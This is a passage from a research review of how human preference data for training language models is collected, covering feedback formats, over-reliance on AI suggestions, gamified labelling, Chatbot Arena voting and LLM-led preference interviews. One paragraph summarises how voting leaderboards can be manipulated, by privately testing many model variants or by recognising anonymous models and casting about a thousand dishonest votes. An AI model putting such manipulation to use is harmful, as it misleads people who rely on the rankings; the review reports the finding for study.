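Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, compared four formats directly. They asked 21 professional designers at a large technology company to judge web pages that a language model had written. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each format:

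- choosing the better of two pages
- writing comments on one page
- drawing boxes or points on a page and attaching comments to them, which the team calls sketching
- editing a page in design software

The team needed preference comparisons for training, so it turned the other three formats into pairs. For comments and sketches, a language model revised the page's code as the designer had suggested, and the team treated the revised page as better than the original. The boxes helped the model find the relevant code. For edits, the team treated the designer's own version as better.

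Six researchers then picked the page they thought was better designed in each pair, without knowing which one counted as better. The team also trained a separate model on each format's data, and the same researchers judged the resulting pages.

| Format | Items collected in equal time | Researchers' agreement | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worst of all versions |
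| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | No clear gain |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | Best of all versions |
| Edits | 64 | 76.1% | Better than the starting model |

A rough calculation gives the same order. If designers and researchers are equally accurate and make independent errors, we can convert agreement to accuracy and then to bits per label, as before. An edit then carries about 0.42 bits, a sketch 0.21 and a comment 0.11. Multiplying by the number of items gives about 37 bits for the sketches, 27 for the edits and 16 for the comments. The binary choices carry none, since agreement was no better than chance.

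This last figure is uncertain because the researchers made only 695 judgements in total. If each format received a quarter of them, the 49.2% has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. If the true agreement were 55%, the binary choices would carry about 78 bits, more than any other format. The poor result after training makes that unlikely, but that result also comes from a small sample of 405 comparisons among six models.

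The formats also produced different kinds of pairs. For the binary choice, designers compared two pages that had both passed an automatic quality filter, so many comparisons were close. An edited page differs from the original because a professional tried to improve it, so we would expect other people to prefer it more often. The agreement rates therefore show that designers can create clearer comparisons than the ones they are given, not that they judge more accurately when they edit. Clearer comparisons may be just as useful to a developer as more accurate judgments.

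The agreement figures and the final judgements both came from the same six members of the research team, so the models may partly reflect their preferences. Designers also know how to fix a poor layout, whereas many crowdworkers could recognise a wrong medical answer but not correct it.

### Feedback buttons in chat products

Chat products collect feedback from users in even simpler formats, such as a thumbs up or down. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs, 63% had regenerated an answer and said whether the new one was better, worse or the same, and 29% had written comments.

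These figures overstate how many users give feedback, because the researchers looked for people who had done so. They are more useful for showing who responds. Over three quarters of the participants were under 35, and 63% were men. Daily users were more likely to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Most people who wrote comments wanted to improve the system's performance, and few wanted to raise a social or ethical concern.

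A thumbs up or down is also harder to use than a preference comparison, because the user isn't rating the answer against another one. A thumbs down may mean that the answer was poor or that the question was impossible. Regenerating an answer does produce a comparison, but people probably do it mostly when they dislike the first answer, so the second will often win even if it is only average. Large amounts of such feedback can still be valuable. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI combined users' reports of false answers with other labelled comparisons to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to invent facts.

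### When people check an AI's suggestion

Some projects save annotators' time by having an AI suggest the label first. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people check such suggestions. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and asked whether each figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand but presented them as coming from an AI.

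The experiment randomly varied whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus. Only the other seven tables counted towards the results.

Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions, even though these definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

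The bonus had no clear effect, and neither did the first three suggestions. When rejecting a figure meant more work, people rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy did not fall. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of annotators flag errors and another correct them, so that nobody saves work by accepting a suggestion.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, those who viewed it more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Sceptics, however, rejected more correct figures.

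The sceptics' higher accuracy depends partly on the material, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. Rejecting every suggestion would have scored 57%, and accepting every one 43%. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and rejects 25% of correct suggestions, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 15%. The sceptic scores slightly higher on these seven suggestions, 72% to 71%. If only one suggestion in ten were wrong, the enthusiast would score higher, 83% to 75%. The experiment also had no group without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped or harmed accuracy.

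### Suggestions for professional annotators

*Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies at Meta that compared annotators with and without AI help. In the first, 46 experienced annotators classified comments on social media posts. Half of them saw answers that a language model had already filled in, along with its confidence.

The suggestions saved about 3 seconds per comment, or 12%, and overall accuracy barely changed (96.5% with suggestions and 96.3% without). But most comments lacked most of the listed qualities, so an annotator could score highly while missing the rare ones. The suggestions had larger effects on individual qualities than the overall average shows. When annotators with suggestions marked a comment as informative, they were right 40% of the time, compared with 62.5% without suggestions. However, they found 67% of the meaningful questions,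 compared with 46% without suggestions.

In the other study, annotators wrote answers to questions about 714 images. One group of ten could ask a language model for a draft but were told not to copy it. Their answers were 39% longer and took 23% more time, partly because the annotators had to read and check several paragraphs.

Overall, auditors who compared the answers without knowing their source judged the assisted answer more helpful in 26% of cases and the unassisted one in 23%, with ties in the rest. But on questions about what was happening in a scene, they judged the unassisted answer more honest in 47% of cases and the assisted one in only 13%. Some annotators had included details that the model had made up. These answers went into training data for Llama 3, where such mistakes can lead the next model to repeat them.

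### How over-reliance can hide behind higher accuracy

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's advice even when it is wrong. Annotators can over-rely on an AI and still become more accurate on average. Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time on their own and an AI is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If each annotator copies the AI on a random half of the comparisons, their overall accuracy rises to 75%, but their accuracy on the comparisons the AI gets wrong falls from 70% to 35%.

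Adding annotators then helps much less. The majority of five people working alone is right 83.7% of the time, compared with 82.6% for five people who see the suggestions. As the number of people grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% without suggestions but only the AI's 80% with them. Copying inflates agreement among annotators, as undeclared AI use does.

### Evidence, critiques and alternative answers

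The form of AI help makes a large difference. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people fact-checking answers from Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the crowdworkers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

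The team tried ten forms of help on these difficult sentences, with separate groups of people. People who saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on the AI too much. Those shown only search results and relevant quotations did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Using people's answers for the difficult sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3% when people had no help and 91.3% when they saw this evidence. If the AI's answers were the same in both cases, this implies that the evidence raised people's accuracy on the difficult sentences from 71% to about 85%.

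As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. A developer who tests an assistant on new annotators could therefore keep using it after it has stopped being useful.

AI critiques, which point out faults in an output, fall between evidence and a verdict. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in code, helped people write more thorough reviews. But Jain and colleagues note that people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who receive a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI, which could remove the benefit of involving them. In a preference comparison, even a critique without a verdict can determine which answer a person picks, for example by listing four faults in one answer and one in the other.

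An AI can suggest more than one possible answer instead of making a single recommendation. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the suggestions were wrong. Showing the second answer did not clearly help people catch errors, though it did not make them worse at it.

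Splitting a question into smaller parts and having people answer the parts the model was unsure about raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts. It made no difference when people had to detect deception. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the parts covered the topic of the conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive.

Another option is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on the AI. This loses most of the time that AI suggestions save, but it gives the developer an independent label. Explanations that argue for both sides can backfire, because people then reject more of the AI's correct advice along with its incorrect advice.

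All these experiments used questions with a known answer. When annotators compare two poems or two styles of reply, nobody can tell from a single label whether they agreed with the AI or gave in to it. Developers could measure how much the AI sways annotators by randomly varying which answer it recommends, much like the test of DxHF's fading described earlier.

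## Points, leaderboards and games for collecting labels

Annotators often accept an AI's suggestion because checking it is tedious. Several teams have tried to make labelling more enjoyable. Some add points, badges or leaderboards to an existing labelling task, while others build games in which people produce labels by playing.

*Quest for quality* (Krohmann, Rank and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 articles on gamified annotation. It included a system only if an ordinary annotation task would remain once the game elements were removed, which ruled out full games. In 26 articles people labelled images or video, and most of the others used text, audio or sensor data. The review's overview of tasks lists no preference comparisons, and its search ended in January 2024. Most of what researchers know about points and badges therefore comes from simpler tasks than comparing two answers from a language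 model.

The evidence is narrower than one might expect from 56 articles. Most of them describe a new system, and only 18 used experiments. Outside research teams adopted only one platform, where people type words that describe the mood of abstract paintings.

### More tags of the same quality

*Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation* (Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues, 2017) tested three common game elements on this platform. The study asked 273 people to tag 15 paintings and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw no game elements. The other three earned 100 points per tag, whatever the tag was. Of these three, one earned only points, another could also reach new levels, and the last also saw a leaderboard with four made-up rivals. Two raters later judged how well each tag captured the painting's mood. The table gives averages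 for each group.

| Group | Tags per person | Tag quality (1 to 3) | Intrinsic motivation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No game elements | 54 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Points | 64 | 1.39 | 4.5 |
| Points and levels | 73 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Points and leaderboard | 76 | 1.42 | 4.8 |

The leaderboard group wrote 39% more tags than the group without game elements. Tag quality and intrinsic motivation (doing a task because it is interesting in itself) did not differ significantly. In all four groups, people who wrote more tags tended to write worse ones.

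The extra tags did not lower the average, which is encouraging, but the average was already low. The result is also hard to apply to preference comparisons. Everyone saw the same 15 paintings, so the leaderboard group wrote more words per painting, about five instead of fewer than four. A preference comparison needs only one label, so points could lead annotators to answer more comparisons or to answer them faster, and faster answers may well be worse.

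### Telling people what the work is for

In an earlier experiment on the same task, *Disassembling Gamification* (Mekler, Tuch and colleagues, 2013) compared points with an explanation of the work's purpose. Half of the 172 participants learned that their tags would help computers recognise the mood of images and so advance science. In each half, only some people earned points.

Points again produced more tags. The explanation did not, but it raised the share of sensible tags from about 93% to 94%. The standard for a sensible tag was lenient, since the team used a German dictionary to identify nonsensical ones. The significance test counted every tag as a separate observation, although each person wrote dozens, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.011 implies. People who had both the explanation and the points also used more emotional words, as instructed.

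Krohmann and colleagues list a meaningful explanation among the best-supported ideas in their review and single out this experiment, but a one-point gain is weak evidence for that. Mekler's team cites two other studies with differing results. In one, people who believed they were marking tumour cells labelled more images than people who were marking "objects of interest". In the other, people who thought they were helping a charity did better work but not more of it.

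The two Mekler experiments have consistent results on motivation. In 2013, points increased reported intrinsic motivation only for people who had received no explanation. In 2017, the researchers told everyone that their tags would improve image classification, and points made no difference to motivation.

Explaining to people how their preference comparisons will be used takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying. It could also change their answers, because people sometimes judge differently when they believe they are training an AI.

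### Matching the game to the person

Some people enjoy competing and others find it off-putting. In *Do Hexad User Types Matter?*, Altmeyer, Zenuni and colleagues (2022) used a questionnaire to classify 29 people by six user types, such as "achievers", who like to master difficult tasks, and "socialisers", who like to interact with others. The participants tagged images in three versions of a task, one with game elements that suited their type, one with elements that did not, and one with no game elements.

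People enjoyed the task more and became more absorbed in it when the game elements suited them, but they did not write more or better tags. With only 29 people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of tailoring. Unlike in the 2017 experiment, game elements in general did raise the number and quality of tags.

*Validation of User Preferences and Effects of Personalized Gamification on Task Performance* found that, among 252 participants classifying images, those who could pick their own game elements performed better than those given a standard set. This doesn't show that the elements they picked suited them better, because choosing may be motivating in itself. In other experiments in Krohmann's review, letting people customise the game either had no effect on quality or reduced it.

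### Adding game elements without changing the task

Many experiments changed the task when they added a game, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered. Gamboa, Niayeshnia and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same in *Game On?*. Crowdworkers looked at five images per session and decided whether a marked box contained a car. They earned 10 cents per session and could complete up to three. The game version added experience points, badges, a progress bar and some choice over the training.

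The first study had 89 usable participants, and a repeat of it had 470. The game version did not significantly change enjoyment, the number of sessions or accuracy in either study. In the larger study, the median accuracy score was 0.89 out of 1 in both versions.

This is good evidence that badges add little to a short, easy, paid task. It is weaker evidence about long or difficult work, because the median worker in both versions completed three sessions, the maximum allowed, which left little room for improvement. The groups were also uneven, with 293 people in the ordinary version and 177 in the game version. If more people quit the game version or failed its checks, those who remained may not be comparable to the ordinary group.

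The repeat study helped check results for smaller groups of workers. Women seemed to enjoy the game version more in the first study and slightly less in the second, though neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. In the second study, women's accuracy score was 0.14 lower in the game version. That result was significant after correction for seven tests, but would not have been after correction for all 21 of the study's subgroup tests.

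Gamboa and colleagues also summarise three earlier experiments. In one, adding game elements led crowdworkers to label more 3D models but make more mistakes, and the increase in quantity shrank as they repeated the task. In another, people who outlined objects as part of a game did much worse than people who outlined them as an ordinary task, apparently because the players concentrated on playing. In the third, immediate feedback made judging image quality faster and more pleasant without affecting performance. This task is the closest of the three to a preference comparison.

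### Badges and money

In *Improving Paid Microtasks through Gamification and Adaptive Furtherance Incentives* (2015), Feyisetan, Simperl and colleagues added points, badges, levels and leaderboards to paid image labelling. This lowered costs and improved accuracy, according to a summary in *Measuring the Effect of “Bottom-Up” Gamification*. The team also studied furtherance incentives, which are rewards offered to workers who are about to stop. They offered some workers money and others a game reward, such as a better avatar. Krohmann and colleagues report that money was clearly more effective.

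*Qrowdsmith*, a later study by Maddalena, Ibáñez and colleagues that shares an author with this one, is less favourable to game rewards. It found that they could work as furtherance incentives, but that people offered them did less and worse work than people who could carry on voluntarily. Paid bonuses again did better than game rewards.

These results may be mixed because points matter most when participants have little else to gain. Participants in the 2017 tagging experiment had only a small chance of winning a gift voucher, whereas crowdworkers mainly work for pay, and a badge may distract them from the next paid task. The positive results from Feyisetan's team show that this can't be the whole explanation.

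### Players give the game what it pays for

*Gamified Crowdsourcing for Idiom Corpora Construction* (Eryiğit, Şentaş and Monti, 2021) describes a game in which players teach idioms to a cartoon bird in a messaging app. They write example sentences and rate each other's. The researchers needed sentences that used an idiom's words literally as well as figuratively, and they also wanted figurative examples in which other words separate the parts of the idiom.

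An early version gave 40 points for these separated examples and 10 to 30 for the others. Players submitted almost nothing but the 40-point type. The team then lowered the points for each type as more examples of it arrived, but this confused people and hardly helped. The final version awarded 10 points for most types and 12 for separated examples, and added 5 points to literal or figurative examples whenever either fell too far behind. A developer who rewards difficult comparisons more highly could expect a similar rush toward them and might need similar corrections.

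Prizes caused another problem. For part of the project, the team gave a gift card to each day's best player. On two days of the Italian prize period, some players submitted near-copies of the same sentence and voted down other people's entries, and the moderators had to ban them. Players were competing with the people they judged, so an honest vote could make them lose the prize.

Most players also left quickly. Of the 460 people who played in Turkish or Italian, 45% played on only one day and 9% played for a week or more. This matters little when the instructions take minutes to learn, but a project that has to train its annotators would lose much of the effort it put into training.

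### Points for agreement and delayed rewards

When nobody knows the right answer, many games award points for agreeing with other players. Krohmann and colleagues warn that players may then try to guess the most common answer, as crowdworkers may when they are paid for agreement.

Delayed rewards are meant to reduce this temptation. In one system that Krohmann and colleagues describe, a player immediately receives a few points and a digital egg. The egg hatches and gives the player more points once there is enough evidence to judge the annotation. This way, the first person to label an item can earn a fair reward even though there is nothing yet to compare the label with.

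Whether the delay encourages correct answers depends on what the game waits for. Suppose a photograph shows a rook, which some players mistake for a crow. If 60% of players recognise it, someone who types "rook" has a 60% chance of matching one other player. If the answer must instead match the majority of nine players, the chance rises to 73%. But if only 40% recognise the bird, the chance falls from 40% to 27%. Waiting for more votes therefore makes a correct answer less likely to match when most players make the same mistake. Waiting for an expert's verdict would solve this, but experts cost money, and the player may have left by the time the egg hatches. Preference comparisons on matters of taste may also have no correct answer for an expert to give.

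### The ESP game

Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish made agreement the aim of the ESP game, which they presented in 2004 in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*. As Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Dungeon*, put it, its players have to read each other's minds. The game works as follows:

1. The software pairs two strangers and shows them the same picture. They cannot communicate.
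2. Each player types words that the other might also type.
3. When both have typed the same word, they earn points and move on. The word becomes a possible label for the picture.
4. Once enough pairs have agreed on a word, it becomes taboo for that picture, and later players have to find another.

The two players share only the picture, so the easiest way for them to agree is to describe it, even if they don't care about accuracy. The taboo words also make players less likely to repeat obvious answers. After several pairs have agreed on "dog", the next pair may have to try "spaniel" or "lead".

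Agreement is strong evidence here because there are so many possible words. If two players ignored the picture and each typed six words at random from a list of 1,000, they would match on at least one word only about 3.5% of the time. In a preference comparison, two people who click at random agree half of the time. They would have to agree on five comparisons in a row for the probability of doing so by chance to fall to about 3%.

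Two strangers who compare chatbot answers may also both know that people tend to pick the longer one, and they could use that to agree and score points without reading. A taboo rule can't prevent this, because there are only two options. The ESP game's design therefore doesn't transfer directly to preference comparisons, though it might work for a related task, such as naming the most serious fault in an answer.

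### Competing to supply the best training data

Yang and colleagues had crowdworkers compete over whose data trained the better model. In their game, each player teaches a dragon to follow commands in a text adventure. The player chooses up to four actions, such as going to the cavern and taking a ring from an orc, and then writes a command that should produce them. Yang and colleagues call the method Mechanical Turker Descent, after Mechanical Turk. Each round has four steps:

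1. Thirty crowdworkers each write at least ten examples within 40 minutes. The game tells them whether the current model already gets an example right.
2. The software trains a separate model for each person, using that person's new examples and everyone's examples from earlier rounds.
3. It tests each model on the other players' new examples and on a shared test set. The people whose models score highest receive a bonus.
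4. All the new examples join the shared data, and the next round begins.

The score for each player is

S = [m · (sum of accuracies on the other players' examples) + t · (accuracy on the shared test set)] / [(N − 1) · m + t]

where N is the number of players, m is the size of the smallest player's set and t is the size of the shared test set. Because every rival's set gets the same weight m, nobody can dominate the test by writing more examples than the others.

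The rule discourages examples that are too easy, because they don't improve the player's model and they give points to rivals. Impossible examples make it harder for rivals to score well, but they also waste the player's training data. Cheating with a friend adds little to a player's score. With 30 players, ten examples each and a shared test set of 200, the friend's examples make up only 2% of the test. Raising accuracy on them from 40% to 100% would add 1.2 points, which would matter only in a close contest.

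After five rounds, a model trained on the players' data carried out 41.8% of test commands correctly, compared with 33.4% for a model trained, for the same total cost, on examples from crowdworkers who received a fixed payment. Accuracy was 40.2% when players had to write exactly ten examples, and fell further, to 38.6%, without feedback on whether the model already handled an example correctly. So most of the gain came from other parts of the game, such as the competition for a bonus.

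The 8.4-point gain partly reflects the test questions, many of which came from players of the game. Yang and colleagues report that the version with exactly ten examples beat the fixed-payment method by 7.5 points on questions from the game, but by only 1.7 on questions from workers paid a fixed amount. The gain was 2.9 points on what is probably the fairest test, a set from an earlier pilot study in which people described randomly chosen actions.

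The competition did produce more useful examples of complicated commands. For commands that required four actions, accuracy was 22.6% with data from the full game and 9.4% with data from the fixed-payment workers. For single actions, the fixed-payment data did slightly better.

These players wrote demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would improve preference labels. A developer could adapt the method by training a small reward model on each annotator's labels and testing the model on everyone else's. Scoring annotators this way might reward careful reading on factual questions but, like other scores based on agreement, it would penalise unusual tastes.

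### Catching an AI's mistakes

Yadav, Tomar and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning*, built a game in which players look for questions that an AI model can't answer about a picture. Each session has ten pictures, and the player has up to 120 seconds to question the model about each one, moving on after marking an answer as wrong.

The game has to discourage players from marking correct answers as wrong. Five of the ten pictures are simple, and the model can describe them without errors, but players don't know which five these are. On these pictures, the software sometimes tells the model to give a subtly wrong answer. Players earn 20 points for each planted error they catch and nothing on the five complex pictures, which supply the data the developers want.

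This is a version of the gold question, hidden inside a game. From the simple pictures, the software estimates how likely it is that an answer marked as wrong really is wrong:

r = f₁ · d / (f₁ · d + f₀ · (1 − d))

Here d is the share of answers with a planted error, f₁ is the chance that players mark such an answer as wrong, and f₀ is the chance that they mark a correct answer as wrong. The software keeps a question about a complex picture only if r is above 0.8. If half of the answers contain planted errors, and players mark 90% of these and 10% of the correct ones as wrong, r is 0.9. If they mark every answer as wrong, r is 0.5 and the software rejects their questions.

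The calculation assumes that an answer marked as wrong is equally likely to be wrong on both types of picture. If the model makes mistakes on only 20% of questions about complex pictures, the same players' marks would be right 69% of the time, although the software would still estimate 90%. Yadav and colleagues argue that some questions the model can already answer do no harm in the training data.

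The game ran inside the messaging app Telegram and attracted more than 50,000 players within weeks. Most were interested in cryptocurrency, and the game offered cash prizes and the prospect of digital tokens as well as points, so its growth can't be attributed to the fun of playing.

The team sampled 3,683 of the players' questions and used 2,683 of them to train the model. In-house staff, not the players, wrote the correct answers, and a language model then edited them. On the remaining 1,000 questions, training raised the model's score, as judged by GPT-4, from 0.147 to 0.477 out of 1. The paper also gives the final score as 0.447, which matches its stated gain of 0.300.

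A large gain was likely on these questions, because players had picked them to expose this model's weaknesses. The model improved on six of ten other benchmarks and got worse on the remaining four. The experiment shows that a game can collect many difficult questions quickly. It didn't compare the game with paid workers or with a version without points, so it can't show whether the game made the questions better.

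### Volunteers who judge chatbots

Two large projects have collected unpaid volunteers' preferences between chatbot answers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them. Volunteers wrote prompts, answered other people's prompts as if they were the chatbot, rated messages and ranked alternative replies. The website awarded points and had a leaderboard of contributors.

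More than 13,500 people produced about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and 461,000 quality ratings, nearly three per message. But 89% of the annotators identified as male, and their median age was 26. A small group of very active people also did a large share of the work, so their tastes count for more in the data. A leaderboard may encourage this pattern. The project did not run a version without one, so it provides no evidence about whether points improved the labels or increased their number.

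Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks the models rather than the people who judge them. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a public ranking. Visitors get free access to leading models and a little suspense before they learn which one they chose. In January 2026, the company behind the site reported more than five million monthly users.

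In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues checked visitors' votes by having experts judge a sample of the same comparisons. Visitors agreed with individual experts 72% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. These rates are high compared with most paid datasets, but one model in these comparisons was usually much stronger than the other. Agreement would probably be lower when voters compare two leading models, where the ranking depends on small differences.

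In 2024, the site's operators found that voters also favored longer and more heavily formatted answers, and they began to publish rankings that adjust for style. The adjustment applies only to the rankings, so a developer who trains a reward model on the individual votes would have to correct for their bias separately. Adjusting for length can also penalize answers that are longer because they contain more useful information.

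Companies have a reason to influence a popular ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, the top scorer would be expected to score about two standard errors above its true level. Outsiders could also cast dishonest votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can usually recognise a model from its answers even when its name is hidden. In the paper's simulation, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

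Visitors write their own prompts, which makes their votes a valuable record of what people ask and like. It also means a developer can't direct visitors to the comparisons that would most improve a reward model, as active learning requires. Visitors lose nothing by voting carelessly, and the site can't use ordinary gold questions to identify those who do, because it has no prepared answers to prompts they have just written.

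## Learning preferences through questions and conversation

A vote on Chatbot Arena shows which of two answers a visitor liked better, but not why. A system can try to learn why by asking people what they want. A reply such as "I read about politics, but only before elections" could indicate what a person would choose in many comparisons. It could also mislead, because people do not always know what they will choose.

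### Interviews by a language model

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, introduced a method called generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 questions a person for up to five minutes, taking the earlier answers into account each time. It then uses the transcript to predict the person's decisions on new cases. The team tried three kinds of question:

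- open questions, such as which online communities the person takes part in and why
- yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health
- invented cases to judge, such as a made-up article about fusion cuisine

Each of the 388 participants said which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like email addresses. For comparison, 86 wrote a description of their preferences instead of answering questions, and 61 labelled existing articles.

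Interviews improved GPT-4's predictions in all three tasks, although in the email address task only asking about invented cases gave a significant gain. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in every task, but the difference was not significant in the moral task. In the article task, interviews also did better than labelling existing articles. People found being interviewed no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

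The main measure of success could reward confidence without accuracy. GPT-4 gave a probability for each decision, and its score was the probability it had assigned to the person's choice. Suppose it gives the right answer the higher probability 60% of the time. If that higher probability is always 0.6, its average score is 0.52. Raising it to 0.9 lifts the average to 0.58 without any new information about the person. Li and colleagues also used a measure that only checks whether GPT-4 ranks accepted cases above rejected ones. The interviews generally still did better on this measure, but the gains were smaller and less certain.

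### Choosing the most informative question

A language model that simply makes up questions may repeat itself or miss something important. In a later study by some of the same researchers, one participant complained that such a chatbot ignored their answers "as though it had its own 'agenda'". That study, *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), introduced OPEN, which keeps an explicit record of what it has yet to learn:

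1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. The system gives each feature a weight. It starts with a bell curve of plausible values centred on zero, which is wider for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. It considers every comparison between two options with two features each, 990 in all, and picks the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most.
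4. GPT-4 turns this comparison into a question with example articles.
5. The system updates the weights after each answer and chooses the next question.

In step 3, OPEN ranks the comparisons by mutual information, as Bıyık and colleagues did with robot movements. A smaller example has two features, science and politics. Suppose a reader gives science a weight of 2 or −2 and politics a weight of 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally likely. An article about neither topic scores 0. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts how often each kind of reader would choose the first option:

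| Reader | Science or neither topic | Politics or neither topic | Science or politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes both | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Likes only science | 88% | 27% | 95% |
| Likes only politics | 12% | 73% | 5% |
| Likes neither | 12% | 27% | 27% |
| **Expected information** | **0.47 bits** | **0.16 bits** | **0.44 bits** |

The system therefore offers a science article and one about neither topic. If the reader picks science, the probability of each of the two reader types who like science rises from 25% to 44%, and that of each other type falls to 6%. Uncertainty drops from 2 bits to 1.53. The predicted chance that this reader would choose science over politics rises from 50% to 76%. Asking the reader to choose between science and politics next would provide another 0.24 bits of information, more than either alternative.

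OPEN can't list every combination of weights, because each weight can take any value. It draws a sample of possible readers, gives more influence to those who would probably have given the observed answer, and draws a new sample around them.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on news articles, with about 40 people in each version of the experiment. After five minutes of questions, each person chose between articles in 15 pairs. OPEN's predictions improved more, and sooner, than those of a system in which GPT-4 wrote the comparisons. Predictions were significantly worse when people saw OPEN's comparisons as lists of features they had to interpret themselves.

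The test measured improvement relative to performance before the first question, which may have favoured OPEN. OPEN's initial predictions are little more than guesses because its weights are centred on zero. A language model may already be able to predict which headlines most people like, which would leave it less room to improve.

Open questions also did better than OPEN's overall result suggests. GPT-4 made far better predictions from transcripts of open questions than from transcripts of comparisons, including those OPEN had chosen. OPEN did better overall because its own prediction method was better, but that method could not use free-text answers. Combining open questions with OPEN's prediction method might work better than either alone.

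### Training a model to ask better questions

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a language model to improve its questions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 110 fictional people, among them the owner of a small bistro in Brooklyn. It also wrote an ideal answer to each of several hundred everyday requests for people with these profiles. The model in training couldn't see the profiles. For each request it held ten short conversations with a second model playing the person, and the algorithm gave each conversation the score

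log p₀(ideal answer | request and conversation)

where p₀ is the probability under the original model. If a question reveals that the person is vegetarian, the ideal vegetarian recipe becomes more probable and the score rises. The algorithm kept the best of the ten conversations and trained the model on its questions, together with the final answer the model gave after it. Without those final answers in the training data, the model forgot how to answer and just kept asking questions.

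After two rounds of training, the model's answers won 72% of comparisons with the original model's, as judged by GPT-4. Much of this gain seems to come from making better use of people's replies, not just from asking better questions. When the original model wrote the answers using the trained model's conversations, the win rate peaked at 57% and fell back to 50% after a third round. Andukuri and colleagues point out that the original model had not learned to use such conversations.

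No real person took part in this experiment. The win rate fell to 65% and 62% when two other models simulated the people. A successor, *TO-GATE* (2025), penalises ineffective questions and trains a separate component to turn the replies into a final answer. It too relies on conversations generated by GPT-4, and the paper acknowledges that real conversations might differ.

Real people can differ from simulated ones enough to erase the gain. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in simulated conversations and then tested them with 283 people. An assistant trained with a role-playing language model earned higher scores in simulation, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time. They preferred the assistant 58% of the time when its simulated user was a model fine-tuned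 on messages from real chatbot users. A larger role-playing model did not help. These assistants were trained for general conversation rather than for asking about preferences, but STaR-GATE also used a role-playing language model as its simulated user.

Simulated people are easier to interview than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found that simulated customers also stay interested when the real customer would have lost interest. A model trained on such users is unlikely to learn that asking too many questions may make people leave.

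Simulations can still be useful for broad comparisons between methods or models. Li and colleagues found that simulated people roughly predicted which kinds of question would work best for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral question. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from the PRISM dataset compared four language models, and GPT-4o then simulated each person in the same experiment. The simulation ranked the models much as people had, but it matched individual judgements far less often than people agree with themselves.

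### Stated rules and actual choices

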